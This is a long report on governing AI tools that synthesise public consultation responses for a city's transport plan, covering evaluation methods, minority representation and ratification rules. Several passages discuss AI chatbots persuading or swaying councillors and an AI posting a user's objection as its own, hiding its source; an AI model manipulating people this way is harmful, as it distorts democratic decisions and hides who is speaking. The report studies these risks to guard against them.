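Recording a view before seeing the AI's recommendation is a weak safeguard on its own. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked 153 people to predict whether applicants would get into a graduate programme. One group worked alone. People in the second group made a prediction, then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and could change their answer. People in the third also gave their own opinion first, but then discussed their differences with the AI. When the AI was wrong, the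 final answer was also wrong in 65 per cent of cases in the second group, compared with 47 per cent in the discussion group.

The discussion worked factor by factor. Participants stated how much each part of an application, such as grades, should raise or lower the chance of admission. The AI then showed its own figures, and the two could argue about any that differed. The AI could also change its mind, using this formula for each factor:

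new AI opinion = [(1 − U) × AI's opinion + S × person's opinion] / (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument, both from 0 to 1. If the AI thinks grades add 20 points, the person thinks they subtract 10, and U and S are both 0.5, the two opinions count equally and the AI changes its estimate to 5. If the person gives no argument, S is 0 and the AI keeps its estimate of 20.

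The discussion group got 60 per cent of its predictions right, compared with 52 per cent for the group that received recommendations, but it did not do significantly better than people working alone. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard cases on which the AI was right only half the time, so people gained by ignoring it more often. With a more reliable AI, the same scepticism could make them less accurate. The participants also worked individually, and their task, predicting admissions, had right answers.

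For a city, this design suits a discussion of options better than a report of what residents said. The report should never change because a councillor argues well. If 12 residents asked for ramps, it should still include their requests after she makes a strong case for buses.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The tool could instead set out evidence for and against each option and leave the conclusion to the reader. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this "evaluative AI". A sheet for the transport plan might look like this, with invented details.

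| | A working ramp on every bus | Buses every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| For | 12 residents asked for it, and 139 agreed when asked. Some cannot travel without it. | 47 residents asked for it, and 158 agreed when asked. It would shorten waits on the main routes. |
| Against | It would delay extra services. | Without new ramps, some residents still could not board. |
| Not known | How many existing ramps work | Whether the city can hire enough drivers |

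Ma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people thought more analytically when they received explanations without a recommendation. This supports leaving out the recommendation, but the experiment tested individuals rather than groups. It also doesn't show whether busy readers would simply count the points on each side.

Whoever chooses the points on the sheet could still steer residents. A sheet with nine points for frequency and two for ramps amounts to a recommendation, and the results on persuasion suggest that the number of points could sway residents even if some were wrong. The city should set the same word limit for each option and let residents from both sides propose points. It should not require the columns to be equally full, because one option may have less in its favour.

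The last row concerns keeping missing information visible. *EJAI* (2026) is a tool for residents preparing for public meetings about data centres. It combines similar notices of missing data with simulated stakeholders and a grid for comparing positions. Its user study had 15 participants and tested these features together, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the notices.

### Arguing the other side

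A tool can also act as a devil's advocate and challenge whichever view seems to be winning. The facilitator in the hiring experiment sent such challenges, but the groups could also receive two other kinds of message from it, so the results don't show how much the challenges contributed.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested challenges more directly in 24 groups of four, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" member who disagreed with them. In one version, the AI questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. This made the atmosphere more flexible and participants more satisfied. In another version, the junior member could also send the AI a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Junior members took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

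A council with one dissenting member might want that second feature, but the experiment gives a good reason to avoid it. The feature also conflicts with traceability, because it hides whether a message came from a person or the software. An AI that openly asks "What would this plan mean for someone who cannot use steps?" avoids both problems. People may still feel they have considered the minority's case when they have heard only the AI's version of it, so the city should also invite one of the 12 to speak.

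CivicChats applies the idea to voters. Researchers at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University built this chatbot to help Americans think about ballot measures, the policy questions that some states put directly to voters. *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*, from UChicago News, describes its three modes. The first answers questions evenhandedly, the second argues against the user's position, and the third asks which values the position rests on and what would change it. Users can record their position as yes, no or undecided and update it as they go.

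The team also built CivicEval, in which a separate AI model checks the conversations against lists of desirable behaviour, such as avoiding flattery and leading language. CivicEval does not measure the chatbot's effect on voters. In the project's newsletter, cichicago's *CivicChats*, the team says it is running a study to compare the three modes with alternatives that don't use a chatbot. The study assesses how well people understand a measure, how confident they are and how well they justify their position, with a follow-up after a month. The team has not yet reported results.

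A tool that always argues against its user can bias a group's decision. Suppose 20 members of a council favour frequency and 10 favour ramps, and each talks privately to such a chatbot. If it converts half of each side, 10 members switch one way and 5 the other, and the vote becomes a 15 to 15 tie. That rate is plausible for an AI that sets out to persuade, since 48 per cent of the people who initially disagreed with the AI in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues ended up on its side. When councillors are about to vote, it is therefore safer for the tool to ask questions than to argue. A shared discussion is also safer than private chats because opponents can reply.

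### Ratifying, amending and refusing

Ratification is an explicit, recorded human decision to adopt, amend or reject a synthesis. It prevents a draft from becoming the city's position just because nobody objected. None of the experiments above tested a formal ratification procedure, so the rules below follow from the definition of advice and from the evidence that people are less likely to make corrections when doing so takes effort.

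The council should hold two votes, one on whether the synthesis fairly records what residents said and one on what the city should do. A councillor who opposes new ramps can then accept that 12 residents asked for them. If the council held a single vote, she could vote against the ramps only by rejecting an accurate report.

Councillors can amend the proposals as they like, one clause at a time. If they want to change how the text reports a group's view, that group must confirm the change, as it must when a resident requests one.

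The council should be able to reject the text easily. An ordinary majority should be able to veto the whole text without having a replacement ready, and the text should lapse if the council doesn't vote on it. A small number of councillors, perhaps two out of ten, should be able to have a clause marked as disputed. If that required a majority, readers of the final text wouldn't see disagreement they should know about.

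The council should give written reasons whether it adopts or rejects the synthesis. If only a rejection needs reasons, adopting it becomes the easier choice. Reasons for adopting it should mention at least one contribution that a councillor has read and one consideration from outside the synthesis, such as the cost. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, so this requirement may help, although how much is unknown. Councillors might ask a chatbot to write their reasons, but that would be less useful if they had to defend them aloud at the meeting.

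The right to refuse also depends on having a workable way to do the work without the tool. In the transport case, ten councillors could divide the 200 contributions and read 20 each. At two minutes per contribution, this would take each of them 40 minutes, and someone would read every request for a ramp. The city should reserve this time before it runs the software. If it waits until the council has rejected a draft, the expected delay will be a reason not to reject it. Working without the tool now and then also helps staff stay practised at reading contributions themselves. Since the AI Act's human oversight duties probably won't apply, the city has to put these rules in its own procedures.

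### Testing whether the draft moves the decision

A supplier may point to a low override rate, meaning that councils rarely change or reject the tool's drafts. This figure alone doesn't show how many drafts have serious omissions or whether councils catch them. Suppose two councils each have an override rate of 5 per cent, having rejected five of 100 drafts. The first council received five drafts with serious omissions and rejected all of them. The second received 30 such drafts and missed them all, but rejected five others because they were too long. A high rate is also ambiguous, since it could result from careful reading, bad drafts or hostility to the software.

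A matched-panel test measures influence directly by giving similar groups different syntheses of the same material. The city recruits 40 panels of five people and pairs panels that are alike in age, political views and use of buses. It then draws lots to decide which panel in each pair reads which draft. Both drafts have passed the same accuracy checks, but one describes the request for ramps and the other mentions only "inclusive design". Every panel gets the same budget and the same information about two options, ramps (option A) and more frequent buses (option B), then discusses them and chooses one.

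The results might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Draft | Panels that chose A | Panels that chose B | Share that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the request for ramps | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Mentions "inclusive design" | 6 | 14 | 30% |

The choice of draft moved the decision by 45 percentage points. With only 20 panels per draft, the margin of error is about 28 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 17 to 73 points. The calculation treats each panel as one result because members of a panel influence each other, and counting 200 separate votes would overstate the test's precision.

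Two drafts could both pass the city's checks and still lead to opposite decisions. The outcome would then depend largely on who picked the draft, or on the chance that produced it, even if the councillors voted freely and the minutes called the text advisory. A difference in decisions is not necessarily a fault in the tool, since people ought to respond to relevant information.

To find out which draft changed the result, the city needs a third set of panels that read the contributions themselves. Five people can divide 200 contributions and finish in 80 minutes. If 14 of these 20 panels choose ramps, the draft that mentions only "inclusive design" probably changed the result. The city can also repeat the test with its safeguards in place. If recording a view first and opening the linked contributions cut the difference from 45 points to 10, that would be good evidence that the two safeguards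 work in combination, though not that either works alone.

The test panels stand in for real councillors, who have party commitments, more experience and voters to answer to. A small test can also miss a meaningful effect. To reliably detect a change from 60 to 40 per cent, the city would need about 95 panels for each draft, or 950 people. That is unrealistic for one transport plan, but several cities that use the same tool could share the cost or require the supplier to pay for an independently run test.

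## Testing the syntheses before use

A matched-panel test is expensive, so a city should run it only on a tool whose drafts already represent people well. The city can check this with an acceptance test, in which the tool processes real contributions and people compare its drafts with what the contributors wrote. The transport city could use the first responses to its own consultation, or those from an earlier consultation on parking.

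Earlier material usually comes with a human analysis to compare against. Analysts miss things too, so a difference between their analysis and the tool's synthesis doesn't prove the tool is wrong. If the council published its analysis, it may also be in the model's training data and the model could repeat its conclusions, so material that never went online is better for testing.

### What to measure and what counts as failure

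The table shows how the city might test a synthesis of the 200 contributions, 12 of which argue for disability access. The figures are invented starting points.

| Measure | Test | Who judges | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Each person rates from 1 to 5 how well the text reflects their view | The contributors themselves | Any of the 12 gives a 1 or 2, and a checker confirms that the text leaves out their point |
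| Informativeness | Readers say, from the text alone, what each group wants and why | Five people who have not seen the contributions | Two or more cannot say what the 12 are asking for |
| Neutrality | Readers rate whether the text favours a side | Equal numbers from each side of the main disputes | One side's average is more than a point lower |
| Invented content | Checkers compare every claim with the contributions | Two people independent of the supplier | One invented claim |
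| Stability | The tool runs 20 times on the same contributions in shuffled order | Staff, with a list of essential points they wrote beforehand | Any listed point is missing from more than one run |

The city should not use a draft that fails any one of the five measures. If it averaged the results, a fluent and balanced text could pass without mentioning ramps.

The tests use different judges because different people notice different faults. A resident can best judge whether the text reflects her own view, but she can't tell whether it misreports someone else's. People who have read all the contributions may fill the gaps in a vague text from memory, so the test of informativeness needs readers who haven't seen them.

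Simple tools often give inconsistent results. LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models*, from London's office for public-sector technology, describes tests in which staff pasted consultation responses into a chatbot. The themes varied from one query to the next, and the analysis left out some responses. Even if all 20 test runs mention ramps, the tool could still omit them in up to 14 per cent of runs, so somebody also has to check the draft that the councillors will receive.

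### What 4,500 raters thought of AI summaries

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports a large-scale test of this kind, using a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers chose ten questions. Five had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open, such as how to improve tipping. A different group of 300 Americans answered each question, and each person wrote one opinion, for a total of 3,000. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of sets of these opinions.

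A separate group of 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each wrote an opinion on the question, then rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four points: how well it reflected their own perspective, how much useful information it gave, how balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with another summary on the same question.

The models' input did not include these raters' opinions, so a low rating for representativeness could mean either that the summary omitted a view that was in the material or that nobody in the material had expressed the rater's view. The transport city can avoid this ambiguity by asking the contributors to rate the summary.

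Collecting thousands of ratings is slow, so many developers ask a language model to rate the texts instead. The researchers tested this by giving several general-purpose models the same opinions, summaries and instructions as the human raters. They measured agreement with a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. No model's correlation with the human ratings exceeded 0.4 on any of the four points. In a later test, the researchers showed GPT-5 five rated examples, and it reached 0.42 on representativeness but only 0.12 on informativeness.

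These figures are low partly because people's ratings are noisy. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so the study cannot show how well two people with the same opinion would have agreed. But the researchers got a better result with DeliberationJudge, a small language model they trained on 3,600 of the human ratings. When they tested it on the other 900, it reached an average correlation of about 0.48. It took about 0.03 seconds per rating, while most of the general-purpose models took more than eight.

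The trained judge is much less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, the correlation between its scores and people's ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. A supplier that offers an automatic quality score for a transport consultation should therefore show that the score agrees with people's ratings on transport. Zaghouani, who prefers human raters, wants their agreement to exceed 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

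### Small differences between 18 models

The researchers used the trained judge to score summaries by 18 models, with between 10 and 300 opinions as input. Average scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini. One point on the original five-point rating equals 0.125 here, so the best and worst models were a little more than half a point apart. Neutrality scores differed by only about 0.02. A buyer probably gains more from testing how a tool uses its model than from choosing among the leading models.

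Scores rose as the input grew from 10 to about 100 opinions and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the models failed to use the additional opinions, but those opinions may mostly have repeated earlier ones. Each summary was scored against the opinions it was based on, so a level score means that the average person was represented about as well among 300 as among 100. Either way, the average can stay level even if the summary omits a few unusual opinions, so a city with 200 contributions should test the tool on about 200.

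In tests with 500 and 1,000 comments, two models represented comments from the beginning, middle and end of the list about equally well. But Enríquez and colleagues cite research that found order did matter, so the stability test should still shuffle the contributions.

### The minority gap

Average scores give little information about the 12 residents. The minority gap is more useful. It is the average representativeness for majority contributions minus the average for minority contributions. To measure it, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives.

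The researchers defined the minority in two ways. They asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and they used software to turn each opinion into an embedding and pick out those with few close neighbours. For tariffs, the software searched separately among supporters, opponents and the undecided, so it found people with unusual reasons rather than an unpopular position. As a control, they also picked opinions at random.

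| Minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought most Americans would disagree with them | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Opinions that software identified as unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Opinions picked at random | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

A gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale. That is slightly more than the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models, so a person's opinion could matter as much as which model wrote the summary. The gap for random groups was close to zero, so the other gaps do not come merely from comparing a small group with a large one.

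Of the people who either felt they were in a minority or made an unusual argument, fewer than 10 per cent did both. Some people who felt alone in their view had written something common, for example that it was too early to judge the tariffs. Another person made the unusual argument that tariffs would restart a conversation about race, but did not feel part of a minority.

Either definition could miss the woman who left the message about ramps, because she may expect most residents to agree with her and 11 other messages resemble hers. The city should define the group by what it asks for, and have a person read all 200 contributions to find its members. If the city relied on the tool's theme instead, it would test only the contributions the tool had already identified.

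These gaps are estimates from the trained judge, not ratings by the people concerned. The judge's agreement with people is moderate. When the researchers used it to rank five models, agreement was weakest on representativeness, where its ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking. A random order would match or exceed that correlation about 18 per cent of the time. The judge might also give low scores to hesitant or unusual opinions whatever the summary contains, and the random groups don't rule this out. Researchers could check this directly by writing summaries that plainly include those opinions and seeing whether the gap disappears.

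When the researchers measured the gap for unusual opinions on all ten questions, it was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, from the smallest to the most capable. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but this result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will close the gap. A better instruction might narrow it. The researchers asked for "an overall summary" and did not mention minority views, so a city could test an instruction that asks for them.

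### How two government tools performed

Public bodies have tested complete tools as well as models. In *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), Britain's Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, assess a tool they developed together. It had already analysed about 200,000 consultation responses.

The tool first runs models over the responses several times, shuffling the responses each time, to propose themes. It then merges similar themes. Officials read a random sample of responses and remove, reword, split or add themes. Finally, several models label each response with the approved themes it mentions, and the tool keeps a label only if most of the models agree. Majority voting doesn't remove mistakes that the models share.

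The team measured accuracy in blind tests, where people analysed the responses without seeing the tool's answers, and in live tests, where they started from the tool's answers and changed whatever they disagreed with.

| Task | Blind | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy (F1) in assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

F1 combines the share of correct themes that the tool found with the share of its assigned themes that were correct. Suppose reviewers think the woman's message concerns access and reliability, but the tool assigns only access. The tool has found half of the correct themes, and everything it assigned is correct, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67.

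The blind figures are the safer guide to what the tool can do alone, because people who start from an answer tend to stay close to it. The comparison is rough because the two settings used different questions and the live tests included improved versions of the tool. Even so, a supplier that quotes only live figures should have to disclose this.

In the blind tests, half of the tool's themes matched none that people had identified. Some may have been real themes that people had overlooked or thought unimportant, and others may have had no basis in the responses. The team used a model to match the themes and did not distinguish between these explanations. A city that wants to know how many of a tool's themes are baseless would have to check the unmatched ones against the responses.

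The department reports that the tool generally agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Most of this evidence comes from questions that crowdworkers had coded. On one question about transport strategy, two of the department's researchers independently coded 50 responses. Their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, while the tool's agreement with the human coding was 0.60. The sample is small, but experienced researchers are a more relevant comparison than crowdworkers if a city would otherwise employ researchers.

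Some difficulties that officials reported would directly affect the 12. Reviewers were unsure whether to keep one general theme on accessible travel or separate themes for different kinds of transport. In the transport case, that choice could determine whether the councillors see a request for ramps or only a heading. The tool lists rare but relevant points separately, as "golden insights", which would suit a small group with a specific demand.

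In the evaluation, the models' confidence appeared close to certainty for every theme assignment the team tested, including those that reviewers considered wrong, so a contract can't rely on a tool's stated confidence in place of human checks. The team also had to rework its instructions and repeat the evaluation when it changed models, so the contract should require the supplier to repeat the acceptance test after every change of model.

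### Whether accuracy differs between groups

The Department for Transport found no evidence that its tool was systematically less accurate for any demographic group. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reports the opposite, apparently by mistake. The team compared accuracy across age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language, using three questions that about 1,200 people answered. These characteristics explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy was slightly higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white respondents, by less than three percentage points, and did not differ significantly between disabled people and others.

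This result is reassuring but narrow. The respondents came from an online platform for paid studies, which requires some fluency with English and computers. Only 11 were aged 70 or over, and too few had any particular disability to compare. The test also covered only how well the tool assigned themes that people had already written, not whether it overlooks some groups' concerns when it proposes themes, which is where the 12 are most at risk.

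Incubator for AI tested the British government's other tool, Consult, for differences by disability. In the consultation on disability benefits, the F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not. Reviewers found that the list of themes missed the point of about 4.4 per cent of responses from each group. But disabled people were probably the majority of respondents, so the result is weak evidence of how Consult would perform in a consultation where they are 6 per cent.

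### How the comparison can flatter a tool

Consult's overall F1 in that consultation was 0.816 when compared with a single reviewer. The F1 between two reviewers was 0.710. An evaluation of a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, done for the Incubator for AI, gives an F1 of 0.76. All of these reviewers started from Consult's answers, so the figures may be too high.

The way reviewers work can change the result a great deal, so a single figure can mislead a buyer. Consult also analysed responses from a website campaign about the same benefits. When two people reviewed each response, Consult's F1 was about 0.46 against one and 0.42 against the other, and the reviewers' F1 against each other was about 0.48. In a later phase, with one reviewer per response, Consult's F1 was about 0.86. The evaluation describes the later result as encouraging but doesn't explain the increase.

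The British government's announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports another comparison. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. This comparison gives the tool two chances to match and each group only one. If agreement means choosing identical themes, the tool must have matched each group between 60 and 69 per cent of the time on average. That is still higher than the groups' agreement with each other, but by 5 to 14 points rather than 28.

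### Coverage, erasure and the problem of opposites

Two measures from Zaghouani's score for draft statements, coverage and erasure, could also screen drafts before people read them. The formula for coverage of the themes is:

coverage = Σₖ wₖ × max sim(c, Cₖ)

For each theme k, the software finds the clause c in the synthesis that most resembles any contribution in that theme. The similarity, sim, is based on embeddings and is close to 1 for texts that are nearly alike. The weights wₖ, assumed to sum to 1, can be equal or reflect the size of each theme.

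Suppose four of the five transport themes have a similarity of 0.9 and disability access has 0.52, the value in Zaghouani's example. With equal weights, coverage is 0.82. If the weights reflect size, disability access counts for 6 per cent and coverage rises to 0.88. Both averages pass Zaghouani's threshold of 0.7 even though disability access falls below it, so the city should apply the threshold to each theme separately.

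The formula for erasure of important criticism is:

erasure = Σₓ sal(x) × (1 − max sim(c, x))

Here x is a contribution that someone has marked as an important criticism, and sal(x) is its importance. If each of the 12 contributions has an importance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.52, erasure is 12 × 0.85 × 0.48, or 4.9. The sum grows with the number of criticisms, so a city comparing consultations should divide it by the total importance, which gives 0.48 in this example.

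Both formulas can score opposite opinions as similar, which is a serious flaw. A simple version of the calculation, which counts shared words instead of using embeddings, shows how this happens. Suppose a resident writes, "The city should put ramps on every new bus." The table compares her sentence with two clauses from possible drafts.

| Clause in the draft | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The city should not put ramps on every new bus | 0.95 |
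| Wheelchair users must be able to board without help | 0 |

The clause in the first draft contradicts her by repeating all nine of her words and adding "not", while the clause in the second supports her without using any of them. The formulas would therefore count her view as covered by the first draft and erased by the second. Embeddings match paraphrases much better than word counts do, so the supporting clause would score well above 0. But embeddings mainly capture a text's topic, so a clause that contradicts her view on ramps could also score high.

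Another weakness of coverage is that one closely matching message is enough for a whole theme to count as covered. If one of the 12 also wrote that transport should be inclusive, the clause about "inclusive design" could match that message closely, and the theme would count as covered even though the other 11 had asked for something specific.

Staff can still use a low score to decide where to look. Since a high score shows only that the draft mentions the subject, someone still has to compare the clause with the contributions.

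### How many contributions to check

People cannot check everything in a large consultation, so the city needs a sampling plan. In each check, two people compare one contribution with the synthesis and record whether the text reports it properly. Suppose they draw 60 of the 200 contributions at random and find no errors. The true error rate may still not be zero. If p is the error rate, the chance of finding no errors in 60 checks is about

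(1 − p)⁶⁰

If the error rate were 5 per cent, the chance that all 60 checks would come out clean is 4.6 per cent. The usual convention is to rule out only rates that would give such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time, so 60 clean checks rule out only error rates above about 5 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives this limit approximately. To bring it down to 1 per cent, the checkers would need 300 clean checks.

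Because 60 is a large share of only 200 contributions, the limit is slightly lower, at eight errors, or 4 per cent. But all eight could be among the 12 contributions on disability access. A random sample of 60 includes only three or four of those 12 on average. If the tool misreported four of them, the sample would have a 24 per cent chance of missing all four. The city should therefore check all 12 and sample the rest, as with the source links.

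| Contributions | Checks | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Disability access | All 12 | The text misreports none of them, if the checkers are right |
| Everything else | 60 of 188 | It probably misreports no more than seven |

At five minutes per contribution, this takes each checker six hours. The plan should also set the number of acceptable errors in advance. The draft should go back if there is any error among the 12. Allowing even a few errors among the other 60 is risky, because in a large consultation the true error rate could be as high as about 8 per cent if checkers find one error, and about 12 per cent if they find three.

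A consultation with 30,000 responses needs a different plan. If 6 per cent of the responses concern disability access, checkers can sample 60 of those 1,800. They also have to look for access responses that the tool filed elsewhere. Even if they checked 300 of the other 28,200 responses at random and found none, about 280 could remain. A keyword search for words such as "ramp" and "wheelchair" would help, though it would miss people who wrote only that they couldn't get on the bus.

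The Department for Transport has a calculator for estimating how many responses officials should read to be fairly sure that no main theme is missing. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes, it gives a sample size of 120, assuming that every theme appears in at least 5 per cent of responses. A theme that appears in only 1 per cent of responses would have a 30 per cent chance of being missing from the sample.

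Checking all 12 contributions shows whether this draft is fair to them, but 12 people are too few to measure the tool's minority gap. If their ratings typically vary by one point, the difference between their average and that of 60 others has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The average gap for unusual opinions in DeliberationBank was about 0.3 points, so the city would probably miss a gap of that size. A tester would need about 175 people in each group to detect it reliably. A supplier could reach that number by pooling about 15 consultations with minorities of this size, and a buyer can reasonably ask for the result.

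### What simulated participants can show

A supplier may offer to test its tool on simulated people, since they are cheap and available immediately. Each is a language model given a description of a person's age, education, home and so on. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents' answers match the opinions of the population they represent. They asked 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions from national surveys, each with two possible answers. The simulated answers differed from the real ones by 29 percentage points on average.

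The simulated people also got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons where one group of real people favoured a policy more than another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49, differed in the opposite direction in 51, and tied in ten. Specifying age, sex, education and region reduced the average error from 41 points to 30, but providing a full life story didn't reduce it further, leaving it at 31. All six models in the study, several of them recent, had similar problems.

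Variety within groups matters even more for testing minority representation. On the original questionnaire, two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for real people. A tool that represents such a uniform population well might still fail with a real one, where people with the same demographic traits want different things.

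Agents in simulated discussions can also change position without being persuaded by each other. In a study by Jang and colleagues, between 35 and 50 per cent of the agents changed position over three rounds. When the agents could not see each other's arguments, the groups still ended in almost the same place for five of the six models. The team also built agents from the records of 498 people surveyed for a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea about two nuclear reactors. These agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

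The city therefore can't use simulated participants to learn whether residents would feel represented by a draft or accept it. Simulated participants are better at producing arguments. In the simulated debates, agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. The city could run such a debate before the consultation opens to find arguments missing from its background material.

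They can also supply test material with a known answer. Staff could have a model write 12 requests for ramps in different words, mix them with 188 old contributions about parking, and check whether the synthesis mentions ramps. The invented people don't need to resemble anyone, because the city already knows what the synthesis should contain. But models tend to write clearly and directly. The woman's real message might begin with a long story about a missed appointment, and the transcript might record "ramp" as "lamp". The city should include some real messages like hers, with the speakers' permission, because a tool that finds only clearly written requests isn't ready to use.

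## Evaluating the tool in a live decision

A draft that passes every acceptance test can still lead to a worse decision. Suppose the transport synthesis correctly reports that 158 of the 200 residents want buses every ten minutes. Because the software collected their views so easily, the city cancelled the public meeting it used to hold, where a bus driver would have told everyone that the depot can't fill its existing shifts. The residents answered without knowing this, and the councillors adopt a timetable that the city can't run.

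An accurate synthesis can also do harm because it is convenient. Councillors may stop reading letters, and residents who would once have argued with each other may just tick a box. To find out whether this happens, the city has to measure how the tool affects the people involved and the decision, as well as evaluate the synthesis itself.

| Outcome | Question | Possible measure in the transport case |
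|---|---|---|
| Quality of reasoning | Do people give reasons and answer objections? | Trained coders score recordings of the discussions |
| Knowledge | Do people learn relevant facts? | The same short quiz before and after, on matters such as the cost of a ramp |
| Equality of voice | Does everyone have a similar chance to influence the result? | Speaking time, and the share of each group's proposals that others discuss |
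| Perceived legitimacy | Do people think the procedure was fair? | A survey before the result is known, and another afterwards |
| Losers' consent | Do people who wanted something else accept the decision as fair? | The second survey, counting only residents whose preferred option lost |
| Influence on the decision | Did the consultation change what the council did? | The council's plans before the consultation, compared with the contract it signs |
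| Ability to deliberate without the tool | Can people still do this themselves? | A discussion of a new subject with the software switched off |

These outcomes can move in different directions, so measuring one doesn't replace measuring the others. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), a study of live discussions, cites research showing that users' satisfaction can be a poor guide to how well they reason. A misleading draft can be very influential, so more influence isn't always better. The matched-panel test can help show whether the choice of draft changed the decision.

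### What the standard instruments miss

Researchers who study deliberation have instruments for some of these outcomes. One is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger, Markus Spörndli and Jürg Steiner published in 2003. Coders use it to score each speech in a transcript on how well the speaker justifies a demand, appeals to the common good, respects other groups and counterarguments, and whether the speaker offers a compromise. For justification, "Put ramps on the buses" scores 0 because it gives no reason, while "Put ramps on the buses, because I can't board without one" would score 2 out of 3 because it connects the demand to a reason.

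The coders don't check whether a reason is true, and they can't score residents who stay silent. Scores may also rise without any improvement in reasoning if a chatbot rewords residents' contributions, so the city should score only what people say unaided.

The Deliberative Reason Index, developed by Simon Niemeyer, Francesco Veri and colleagues, scores a group. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "everyone should be able to board unaided", and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings. The closer these two correlations are across all pairs, the higher the group scores. Suppose the wheelchair user and the shopkeeper rate the considerations very differently, with a correlation of −0.6. If their rankings also have a correlation of −0.6, they disagree about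 the options as much as they disagree about the reasons. If their rankings have a correlation of 0.7, at least one of them may not have worked out which option fits their reasons.

A group can therefore score well without agreeing, which suits a consultation meant to bring out conflicts. But the index can't detect a false belief that everyone applies consistently, or a member who dominated the discussion. A persuasive synthesis could also raise the score by giving people a conclusion and ready-made reasons for it.

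The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* (2021) cover the whole procedure. Evaluators use surveys, interviews and observation to assess whether the design was sound, how participants experienced the deliberation, and what the public authority did with the result. The city needs a checklist of this kind, since neither index would reveal that the council ignored the residents. But an evaluation of one consultation has no comparison case, so it can't separate the effect of the software from that of a good facilitator or an interesting subject. The guidelines and the two indices also don't test what participants can do after the software is removed.

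### An experiment in which everyone lost

Losers' consent is hard to study because researchers need people who didn't get what they wanted. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) therefore arranged for all 181 participants to lose. The participants were Americans with at least a year of work experience, recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid studies. They voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic applicants over foreign ones.

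The researchers tested two features. One was a 45-minute spoken interview, in which an AI asked about the participant's life, work and views on the three subjects. The other was a map of other people's experiences, which placed each interviewee according to a model's prediction of their support for the proposal and how relevant their experience was. Participants had to open the profiles of three people with low, medium and high predicted support. Each profile described the person's life and included audio from parts of their interview. Participants then guessed how each person would vote. On average they opened four profiles and listened for six minutes.

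In this two-by-two design, chance determined whether each participant got both features, one or neither.

| | Saw the visualisation | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI interview | 42 people | 48 people |
| No interview | 44 people | 47 people |

Participants then saw a simulated decision that went against their own vote. For those who used the visualisation, the researchers had chosen the interviewees on the map so that their average support matched the announced result. Each of these participants therefore saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them about the higher minimum wage.

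The table shows the visualisation's effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.71 means that the average person who saw the visualisation reported more trust than about 76 per cent of those who didn't, if the answers follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Effect of the visualisation | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that they had learned about the topic | 0.93 | 0.63 to 1.23 |
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
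| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |
| Certainty about their own position | −0.13 | −0.33 to 0.07 |

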